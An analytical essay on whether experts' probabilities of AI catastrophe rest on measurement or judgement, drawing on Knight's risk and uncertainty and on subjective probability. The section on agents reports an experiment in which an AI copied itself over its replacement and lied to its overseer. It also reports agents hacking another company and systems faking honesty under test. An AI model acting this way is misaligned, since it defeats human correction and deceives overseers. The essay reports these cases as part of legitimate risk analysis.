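# Do expert warnings of AI catastrophe rest on measured risk or on judgement?

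## Risk, uncertainty and the warnings about AI agents

Some researchers who build artificial intelligence also warn that it could lead to catastrophe. They worry mostly about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using the internet. Many of these researchers attach a probability to catastrophe, and some call continued development a gamble. Whether their probabilities are the same kind of number as those that insurers and weather forecasters publish depends on how they were produced. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about when it is meaningful to assign a probability to a single, unprecedented event.

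In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He wrote after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger gave the figure as his own view, as the Financial Express pointed out in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and Anthropic has not adopted it. Newspapers wanted to know where it came from. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* over an article that reports the researchers' fears and the optimists' replies, and contains no calculation. The Canadian newspaper L'Express asked outright how anyone could calculate such a thing, after months in which people in the field had offered 0.1%, 10% and even 100%. (It credited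 the 10% to Coxon, where other outlets credit Hubinger.)

People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), for "probability of doom". L'Express, relying on a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. This was probably Tim Tyler, who used it in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, later made it popular, and by December 2023 it was common enough for Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* to explain it to general readers. The name follows textbook notation, in which P(A) is the probability of an event A. The notation doesn't show how anyone arrived at the number, and people also differ on what they count as doom.

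### Risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all, and found he first had to ask what people know about the future. He distinguished three situations in which people speak of a probability.

A perfect die is equally likely to land on any of its six faces, so the chance of a six is one in six. Knight thought it would be "ridiculous" to check this with a few hundred thousand throws.

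House fires are different, because no one can work out from first principles how many houses in a town will burn next year. Insurers instead count how many have burned. Suppose that fire destroys 20 out of 10,000 similar houses in a typical year, and that each costs $300,000 to rebuild. The expected loss is $6 million a year, or $600 a house. An insurer who collects a little more than that from every owner turns an unpredictable disaster into an ordinary cost. But the figure applies to the group, and Knight doubted that anyone would confidently assign one particular building a "real" chance of burning on one particular day. The figure also depends on how alike the houses are, so insurers keep dividing their classes (timber from brick, for example) and adjust the rate for a house that differs from the rest of its class.

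Knight gives the example of a manufacturer who must decide whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer measures what he can and makes an estimate, but he cannot work out how likely it is to be wrong by counting past failures, because there are no thousand earlier factories in the same position. Knight called it "manifestly meaningless" to speak of calculating that probability or of finding it by studying a large number of cases.

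In his next chapter, Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. People use "risk" for both in everyday speech, so a phrase like "a 10% risk of extinction" can sound like an insurer's figure when it is closer to the manufacturer's estimate.

Knight thought that people can and do estimate the probability of events without precedent, though he is easy to cite against anyone who puts a number on one. He held that a businessman forms a probability judgement and a sense of how far to trust it, and acts on both. He saw "all gradations" between the cases an insurer can tabulate and the unique decision, and thought that some basis of comparison probably always exists. He also described a way to turn uncertainty back into risk. If we tabulate how often a person's estimates have turned out right, that person's next estimate belongs to a class with a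 known rate of error. Human extinction through AI lies very near the unique end of Knight's scale, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to record it if it did.

### Probability as the price of a bet

Five years after Knight's book, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey developed a view under which the manufacturer's number is as much a probability as the insurer's. Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently reached a similar view, and the American statistician Leonard Savage gave it an influential mathematical form in 1954. For all three, a probability can be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something, and it can be measured by what that person would stake on it.

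Under the betting definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces to de Finetti, a person's degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If she would buy or sell a ticket for ten cents that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, she gives rain a probability of 10%, and she needs no record of past rainfall to do so. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the surgeon who performed the first heart transplant and told his patient he had a 70% chance of survival. The figure made no sense as a frequency, since no one had done the operation before, but it did make sense as a report of the surgeon's confidence.

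Such numbers have to follow the laws of probability. Suppose a woman gives each of two horses a 30% chance of winning a race, but gives only a 50% chance that one of the two wins. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each horse for 30 cents that pays a dollar if that horse wins, and buy from her for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if either wins. Whatever happens in the race, the payouts cancel and he keeps ten cents. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Ramsey observed that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is open to one, and a later theorem shows that keeping to those laws protects against it.

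This is a real but weak constraint, because it rules out beliefs that contradict each other but still allows consistent beliefs that are false. A person who gives extinction by AI a probability of 0.1% and a person who gives it 90% can both be consistent. The standard rule for learning from evidence does not quickly bring them together either. Under that rule, when a person becomes certain of some evidence E, her new probability for a claim X is the probability she previously gave X supposing E were true. If a test result is four times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, someone who began at 50% moves to 80%, and someone who began at 1% moves to about 4%. Both have reasoned correctly. With enough evidence of this kind the starting points stop mattering, but there is little of it for an event with no precedents.

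Ramsey, the founder of the subjective view of probability, wanted degrees of belief to be more than consistent. He said that the best degree of belief to have that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome would in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. He therefore used frequency as the standard where one exists, but there is no such frequency for the end of humanity.

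Bets on that event have a further defect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. He could never have spent the winnings, so the price he paid reveals very little about what he expected. One repair is to ask what price a person thinks fair, whether or not she would bet. Ramsey had a deeper one, which replaces money with preferences. Suppose that someone cannot choose between having A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X happens and C if it does not. Write u for how much she values each. Then her probability for X is

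P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If she values a day at the sea at 10, a day in the park at 1 and a day at home at 0, and is indifferent between a certain day in the park and a gamble that gives her the sea if X is true and home if not, her probability for X is 1/10. Ramsey set the values using gambles on something she does not care about, such as a coin toss. The method works for choices like seaside trips, but it is much harder for a person to say how many ordinary goods she would trade against the survival of everyone, and it is doubtful that people know their own preferences that well.

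### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Two people can both say "50%" while knowing very different amounts. In Knight's example, an urn holds three red balls for every black one. A man who knows only that both colours are present has to bet as if the chances were equal, while a man who knows the proportions gives red 75%. Someone who looks inside without counting can form a rough estimate, perhaps "mostly red", which is better than knowing only the colours but worse than a count.

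The man with the count is still unsure which ball will come out, and no further study of the urn's contents will help him. What is left is randomness. The ignorance of the man who knows only the colours is of a kind that he could remove by tipping out the urn. Engineers speak of aleatory uncertainty for randomness and epistemic uncertainty for lack of knowledge. (Daniel Ellsberg later used urns with unknown contents to show that people treat the two differently when they choose.)

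A 10% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction almost entirely reflects lack of knowledge rather than randomness in the world. Whether present training methods produce agents that resist correction is already a fact about those methods, which researchers may or may not discover in time. How governments and companies will respond depends on choices that people have yet to make. The estimate can therefore change a great deal in a short time because researchers learn something new, even if the AI systems themselves stay the same.

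Some philosophers hold that how strongly evidence supports a claim is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, much as the evidence in a criminal case may support one suspect's guilt more than another's. On that view, Hubinger's number could be right or wrong today as an assessment of the evidence. Ramsey was sceptical, saying that he could not perceive such relations of support and that people who thought they perceived them disagreed about them. The spread of estimates from 0.1% to 100% fits his complaint fairly well, though some of it surely comes from people having different evidence and definitions.

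### Why the warnings centre on agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful version of the argument behind such estimates, whatever the number. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Canadian computer scientist who also heads the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research for governments. He and his co-authors define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and it grows with intelligence, with how firmly the system pursues its goals, and with what they call affordances, the range of actions open to it. A completely paralysed person, for example, has no affordances, however intelligent they are.

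The argument starts from AI systems that pursue goals over many steps. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that an AI's slip might kill one person, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period, which only a system that plans could carry out. Companies are building such systems because they can take over whole jobs. Internet access already gives them wide scope, since the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely. Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times object that even the strongest AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the worst attempts easy to stop. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agent could pay people, persuade them or hack the systems they depend on.

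An AI agent cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, as are knowledge and control of its surroundings. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and they can arise without malice and without anyone programming them in. Bengio described an experiment by Apollo, a research group, in which an AI system found in its files that a new version would replace it. The system copied itself over the new version and then told the human in charge that it did not know what had happened. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and a sceptic of the danger, answers that even a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself. This is a better reply to the claim that AI would have a survival instinct than to the claim that it would preserve itself in order to reach other goals. But the experiment is also weak evidence, because it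 was a controlled test, and Bengio himself said that the systems were "not really escaping".

If agents tend towards such goals, developers would need a way to set the goals safely, and Bengio and colleagues hold that nobody has one. A developer can specify a goal badly, so that the agent does what the goal literally says but defeats its purpose, as people do when they exploit loopholes in a law. Or the developer can specify it well and the agent can learn a slightly different goal, which leads to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. The usual objection is that companies test and monitor their systems and that societies fix problems as they appear, as they did with the Y2K computer bug. This objection applies better to failures that are small and appear early than to an agent that passes its tests because it has learned to pass them.

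Others hope for a bargain between humans and AIs. Bengio and his co-authors think such a bargain would be unstable. Agreements hold when neither side can be sure of winning, as between two nuclear powers, but a sufficiently capable agent might not need to keep its side of one. They compare such an agent to an invasive species, which competes with native species for the place they already occupy. This analogy assumes the imbalance of power that sceptics dispute.

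The last step in the argument is competition between developers. The gains are so large (human-level AI is worth 10 quadrillion dollars by one cited estimate) that each company and each country has a reason to move before it is safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes this race as an amplifier, which makes every other danger more likely and more severe. The main objection is that developers sometimes do stop. OpenAI temporarily paused the training of a powerful model in 2026, after a swarm of about 700 of its agents had hacked into another company. A pause by one company does less to slow the race than restraint by all of them would.

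No step in this chain yields 10%, or any other rate. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that the likelihood of such events is very difficult to ascertain, and they rest their case on the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold back from an action whose harm could be extreme and whose probability is unknown. In the same paragraph, though, they call the likelihood "non-negligible" and cite surveys in which many AI researchers put it above 10%. The two descriptions are compatible, because a person can have good reason to think a probability is well above zero without having a good way to estimate it. But the arguments mostly establish that no one has shown the scenarios to be impossible, which is true of many things, whether their probability is 0.001% or 50%, so a figure above 10% needs some other support.

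### Three grounds for a number

A probability of catastrophe could come from frequencies, and some are available for AI agents. A tester can run the same task a thousand times and count how often the agent leaves the limits set for it. Anyone can also count reported incidents, which rose sharply in 2026 according to the Los Angeles Times. But these are rates of small failures. Using them to estimate the chance that everyone dies requires an assumption about how small failures grow into large ones, which the counts don't include.

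A tested model can sometimes provide a probability when a count of past cases cannot. Physicists give a radium atom a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, even if no one has ever observed that atom, because the law behind the figure has held up in a great many measurements. A comparable model for AI would describe how capabilities, safeguards and human responses combine to produce harm, and would have a record of correctly predicting lesser accidents. A model without such a record can still produce a number to several decimal places, but that number is only as good as its builder's guesses.

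The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, as with the surgeon's 70% and the manufacturer's estimate. Judgement can be well informed, and people rely on it for most of their important decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think judgements about extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Readers cannot check such an estimate by repeating a calculation. They can only ask what reasons the person had and, as Knight suggested, how accurate that person's earlier estimates were.

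## Establishing what a warning claims

To assess the reasons for a probability, readers first need to know what event it refers to. In September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) listed several estimates of the probability of "doom": 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Scribner noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The estimates also cover different periods, and some are conditional, so they cannot be compared directly.

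A reader can work out what a warning claims by asking which event the speaker means, by when, on what condition, in whose judgement and on what stated basis. It helps to look for the answers in the speaker's own words, because reporters and editors often change one of these details by accident.

### Taking a warning apart

Paul Christiano is a good first case because he has given several figures and explained what most of them mean. He helped develop the training method that made modern chatbots usable, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by saying that he saw a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop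 them, including Donald Trump, would have no more success than one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after.

A takeover and mass death are separate events. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 30%, and expects half of all takeovers to kill most people, puts the chance of mass death from a takeover at 15%. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, a top researcher says AI "will probably kill most of us", a much stronger claim than the one Christiano opened with.

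Christiano's estimates for roughly the next year differ widely depending on the event. When he joined the OpenAI board, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that in November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. The same month, as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, he gave "maybe 20 percent" as the chance that within a year misaligned AI stops "you" from living normally, because you are dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. A long power grid failure after an AI attack might count towards the 20%, but it would not count as a takeover.

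The word "doom" is even vaguer. In 2023 The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* reported that Christiano saw a "50/50 chance of doom" once AI systems reach human ability. In a blog post that spring, he gave three probabilities that could each be taken as his p(doom): 22% for an AI takeover, 11% for most people dying because of one, and 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI.

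The period a warning covers can also be unclear. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, discussed a 10% chance of extinction "within a decade" on the BBC in September 2026. A month later he spoke to the Guardian, and the Chinese account of that interview, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), reports that he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within the coming decades. If "decades" means thirty years, a 10% chance over that period is a much smaller yearly risk than 10% over ten years. Even reporters who were in the room sometimes disagree about the period. Christiano saw a "material" risk of takeover within six to 12 months according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), but within six to 18 months according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime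 soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*.

Conditions are the easiest part of a warning to lose, because they make a sentence longer. Christiano told his audience that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Infobae adds that he expects the real probability to be much lower, since he does not expect the industry to go that fast. Wilkins opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds humanity gets over the next year or so, which removes the condition and adds a timeframe. An overall estimate also depends on how likely the condition is and how high the risk is if it isn't met. For example, if the fastest path has a 20% chance, and a takeover has a 50% chance on that path and 10% on all others, the overall probability is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%.

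Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% without attaching a condition, but he later explained what worried him. He thinks that present chatbots carry a low risk of extinction and that the danger comes from superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve AI systems. His figure therefore already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence within the decade. If he gave it an even chance of arriving by then, he would have to put the chance of extinction given its arrival above 20%.

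It also matters whose judgement a sentence reports. Hubinger wrote that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, then gave the number as what "I personally think". He attributed the belief that it could happen to his colleagues as well as himself, but the probability only to himself. Coxon, who had worked with people building AI at two companies, was also reporting other people's beliefs in saying that they think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On the BBC, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, put Hubinger's 10% estimate to Hinton, who replied that it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Hinton had given similar figures before, but treating the September exchange as a second, independent 10% largely counts Hubinger's estimate twice.

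The table applies these questions to the main figures. Each is the speaker's own judgement, except where the table notes otherwise.

| Speaker | Event | By when | Condition | Figure | Stated basis | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None, but the worry is future superintelligence | More than 10% | Personal view | Financial Express |
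| Hinton, Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" (Hubinger's figure, which the presenter put to him) | "Nobody knows how to estimate it" | NDTV Profit |
| Hinton, Oct 2026 | Extinction | Coming decades | None | 10–20% | Meant to convey seriousness, not to predict | 凤凰网 |
| Amodei | Something goes badly wrong for civilisation | No date | None | 10–25% | None given | Scribner |
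| Christiano, Sept 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% | Subjective beliefs, no precise model | Christiano's statement |
| Christiano, Nov 2026 | AI takeover | No date | Fastest and easiest path | About 50% | Subjective opinion | Wilkins |
| Christiano, Nov 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | None | About 10% | Subjective opinion | Constantin |
| Christiano, Nov 2026 | Death, enslavement or serious disruption through misaligned AI | One year | None | "Maybe 20 percent" | Subjective opinion | Wilkins |
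| LeCun | "Doom", undefined | No date | None | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Any guess is a wild one | Scribner |

Amodei gave his range of 10% to 25% in a 2023 podcast interview. It combined failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, and conflicts that AI might provoke, so it would include a war that began over AI even if every system had done exactly what its operators wanted. Hubinger is worried about AI that nobody controls, so he and Amodei answered different questions, although they work at the same company.

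### What the speakers say about their own numbers

None of the people in the table claims to have measured anything. Christiano is the most explicit about this. In his September statement, he wrote that his numbers express subjective beliefs and communicate "roughly how big I think the problem is", and that he has no model that would produce precise or stable estimates. In Toronto he repeated that any figure is an expression of subjective opinion. Such numbers are legitimate under Ramsey's view of probability, but a newspaper that prints "4%" and "15%" without the explanation leaves out something Christiano thought important.

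Hinton's position is less clear. In August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. In September he told the BBC that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but also, in the fuller version in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. These statements are in some tension, though a person can reject a number without having a better one if they have some evidence against it. The reason Hinton gave was that humans have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves. This is a good reason to distrust every estimate, whether 1% or 10%, but it doesn't by itself show that the true figure is on the high side.

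A month later Hinton explained that he had meant to convey a real possibility of something extremely serious, not to make a prediction. He compared it to a car that nobody would get into after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. On this account, he used "10%" much like a strong adjective. That is a legitimate use of a number, but it makes the figure unsuitable for any calculation in which 5% and 20% would give different results.

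Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's figure on this ground. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said on a podcast, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). He is right about the figure, and Hinton has more or less agreed with him. But Huang has also insisted that AI has virtually no chance of causing extinction by 2030. That estimate is a judgement about the same unprecedented event and has no more measurement behind it than Hinton's 10%, although the short deadline makes it easier to defend. Hinton replied on CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before.

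### Converting the figures to a common period

Suppose that the danger were the same every year. If the chance of catastrophe in any one year is *a*, humanity gets through *n* years with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, and the chance *P* of a catastrophe at some point in those years is

P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, which gives a = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. This is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived the previous years. A 20% yearly risk adds up to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, over ten years. Although 20% is only twice 10%, a 20% risk over one year is about nineteen times the yearly risk implied by 10% over ten years.

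Even two figures of 10% can be far apart. In his book *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord gave AI about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. At a constant rate that is roughly 0.1% a year, a tenth of the rate that corresponds to Hubinger's figure. (Ord's event is also wider, since it includes disasters that leave survivors but permanently destroy humanity's prospects.)

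However, no speaker claims a constant rate, and Christiano's two September figures are inconsistent with one. A steady 4% a year would give 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, over three years, but he said 15%. Both figures can hold only if the yearly chance rises to an average of about 5.9% in the second and third years. This fits his stated reasons, since he expects AI systems to take over more of AI research and speed it up. The rate could equally fall later. If most of the danger lies in the arrival of superintelligence, the risk would be much lower once the world had come through it safely, and a person could consistently say 20% for next year and 30% for the next decade. So none of the speakers has forecast 89%, and a headline attributing that figure to Christiano would be wrong.

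Two comparisons between one person's probabilities need no assumption about rates. An event is at least as likely over a longer period as over a shorter one within it, and it can't be more likely than a wider event that includes it. Christiano's 20% therefore implies that his probability of the same wide event within ten years is at least 20%, and that his probability of extinction within one year is at most 20%. It sets no limit on his probability of extinction within ten years, which is what Hubinger estimated, so the published figures can't show which of the two men is more worried about the event that started the argument.

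Comparing one person's estimates over time is easier, though it still takes care. If "loss of control" in September and "takeover" in November are the same event for Christiano, his estimate for the next year rose from 4% to about 10% in two months. One reason, Infobae reports, is that he found AI's advances in mathematics during October extremely alarming, and his probability that AI progress will keep accelerating had risen from a half to about two thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence. That explains only part of the change. Even if all of the danger came from such acceleration, the increase would multiply 4% by four thirds, giving 5.3%. The rest must come from other evidence, a difference between the two events, or the instability he had warned of when he gave the first number.

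### Warnings without a probability

Many of the best-known warnings give no probability, and readers tend to assume one. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the leading American laboratories, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement names the event but gives no date, condition or probability. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could sincerely sign it, because a small chance of losing everyone may deserve as much effort as a larger chance of losing some. The signatures show that many informed people think the risk is worth serious attention, but not that they put it at 10% or any other particular figure.

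Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a conditional claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It concerns what happens if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so converting it into a p(doom) requires multiplying by the chance that someone does. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* nevertheless lists Yudkowsky's near-certainty beside the estimates of Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei, as "different numbers on the same claim". Yudkowsky wants governments to prevent anyone from building such AI, by force if necessary. A reader who accepted the whole book but expected such a ban to work could put extinction at 5%, while one who rejected half of the book's reasoning but thought superintelligence was certain to come could put it at 50%.

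Other warnings are comparisons. Christiano told his Toronto audience that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", which became the headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The most likely cause of death only has to be more likely than each other cause, so its probability can be well below 50%. Suppose the largest other cause accounts for a quarter of the deaths that AI does not cause. If AI kills a person with probability q, that other cause has a probability of (1 − q)/4, and AI becomes the most likely cause once q passes 20%. Christiano's sentence is also about how people will eventually die, with no time limit. Wilkins turned it into a claim that AI accidents will be the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", which does not follow from the words he quotes.

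LeCun's sceptical remark works the same way. A reader can't get a number from "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" without a probability of nuclear holocaust, and no frequency exists for that either. Someone who thinks nuclear war is quite likely this century could agree with LeCun and still be alarmed about AI.

### Roulette, aircraft and fog

Several of the experts compare the risk to gambling, either alongside a numerical estimate or instead of one. These comparisons differ in whether they assume known odds, who bears the loss, who agreed to play, what there is to gain, and whether the player can stop.

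Bengio has called the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has used the same image for private AI companies and has blamed governments for letting them play. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a one-in-six chance of firing. That probability follows from how the gun is built, as with Knight's die, but AI has no comparable structure from which to calculate the odds. Taking the image literally would also mean deciding whether a year of research or the release of a new model counts as pulling the trigger. The choice matters because the risk grows with each pull. If the cylinder is spun again each time, the probability of death rises from about 17% for one pull to 67% for six.

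The Russian roulette comparison is more useful for showing the lack of consent. A roulette player normally points the gun at his own head. In Bengio's and Russell's version, a few developers point it at everyone, including themselves, and nobody else has agreed to the game. The comparison is less fair about gain, because a roulette player wins little or nothing, while developers expect new medicines and great wealth, some of which would reach the people they endanger. A roulette player can also put the gun down and lose nothing, whereas an AI company that stops has to reckon with competitors who continue.

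In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and he uses Russian roulette to convey the size of that risk. The figure covers every source of catastrophe, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so it is a mistake to quote it as his estimate for AI. His estimate for AI alone is one in ten. He also warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. The odds in Russian roulette don't have this uncertainty, because anyone can work them out by looking in the cylinder.

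Christiano's coin flip means 50%, which he softened with "something like". The comparison is imperfect because a coin's odds are known and fixed, whereas his point was that the odds with AI depend on how developers behave. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, made the same point when he called the race to build AI with general human abilities a "very risky gamble". According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the faster companies race, the less likely it is that anyone finds a way to control such systems in time. He gave no odds, and his argument implies that there is no single figure to give, because companies could improve the odds by slowing down.

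The comparison with an aircraft comes from a 2023 New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing. They took the figure from a survey of AI researchers. Hinton's car that may overturn is a simpler version. Most people would rightly refuse to board, because fewer than one commercial flight in a million ends in a fatal crash. But the comparison makes a guess sound like an engineer's finding, because aircraft engineers have test results and accident records, and AI researchers have neither for extinction.

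It also gives passengers a choice that most people do not have with AI. A nervous traveller can stay at home, while an AI catastrophe would kill people who never used the technology. Russell draws a different lesson from aviation in *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report carried by Prothom Alo. He wants governments to license AI as they license aircraft, medicines and water supplies. Under licensing, passengers do not have to work out the odds, because the manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before anyone boards. They consent through public institutions, as most people do to most technical risks.

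In 2025 Bengio used another image to introduce LawZero, his non-profit organisation for safer AI. A family drives through thick fog up a new mountain road with no signs or guardrails. There are steep drops on either side, and there may be a great prize at the top. This fits the state of knowledge far better than a revolver does, since a driver in fog doesn't know the odds of going over the edge and may know only that it is somewhere near. The image also includes a possible gain and passengers who share the danger without steering, and the driver can respond sensibly by slowing down or waiting for better visibility.

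The fog drive comparison leaves out the race, because no other car is trying to reach the top first. It is a fair picture of ignorance about where the danger lies, but a sceptic would make the more basic objection that, by including a cliff, it assumes there is a fatal danger to find. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous in the way most machines are would picture the fog over a flat plain, where the worst outcome is driving into a ditch.

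When Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", he did not specify the gamble or imply any odds. The important word in his charge is "our", because the companies decide whether to gamble and stand to gain the most, while everyone bears the loss. He comes close to saying that no single company can stop, since he describes Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first". This is why he suggested agreements between companies on the pace of development, and even a temporary ban on making AI systems more capable.

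Bengio has used the word "bet" for something narrower. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in April 2026, he asked companies not to design the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust, and called the practice a "crazy, dangerous bet". His reason was that such systems can tell when people are testing them and may only be pretending to be honest. This bet is a single decision that a laboratory can make or refuse, and the objection to it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

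### False precision, or a complaint about consent

Critics object that numbers and comparisons to games of chance together make guesswork look exact. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing in Canberra, told AFP that percentages of this kind are "absolutely unscientific". The economist and columnist Tim Harford accepts that the world needs serious conversations about regulating AI, including how to stop it from killing everyone, but in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) he doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to begin them. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate total would have been useless, because the planners had not asked whether people would compute on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. In the same way, a person could know that the chance of "doom"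 was exactly 10% and have no idea what to guard against.

The usual reply is that the comparisons are about stakes and consent, and that their odds are incidental. This is true of Coxon's accusation and Bengio's fog, which contain no odds and so can't give a false impression of precision. It is much less true of the aircraft comparison, which depends entirely on the 10%, because everybody would board if the engineers had said "one in a billion". Russian roulette lies somewhere between. Its point about who holds the gun would survive a change from six chambers to sixty, but the comparison would look very different with six billion.

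The complaint that companies are gambling with other people's lives without their consent also depends on a claim about probability. People who live under a flight path never voted to accept the risk that an airliner will fall on their house, but few of them call the airlines gamblers, because the chance is so small. The claim about AI can be very rough, and "not negligible" would be enough for most listeners. But sceptics such as LeCun and Huang deny even that, and a comparison with a loaded gun gives them no reason to change their minds.

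## Tracing a probability to the reasoning behind it

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can defend a probability only by appealing to past cases, a model or personal judgement. They think that neither past cases nor a model can support an estimate of extinction by AI, and that personal judgement gives governments too little to act on. When they reissued the essay in 2026, they judged the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

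An estimate from past cases needs a reference class, the set of earlier events that the forecaster treats as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is never a single correct class. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro would have had precedents, since a forecaster could class it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. None of these helps anyone judge whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

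The candidates also suggest opposite conclusions. People have feared many technologies and none has killed everyone, which suggests a low risk, but species that met a more intelligent competitor have often done badly, which suggests a high one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the comparison with species seriously but finds two weaknesses. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

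Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar complaint about models. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a brain. That assumption is shaky, and even a correct answer would leave open whether people could control the result. Judgement remains, and they call the numbers it produces "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view a forecaster's hunch must itself come from past cases or from some picture of how the world works, so the word "subjective" only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. (They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't stand in for the explanation when the event is this rare.)

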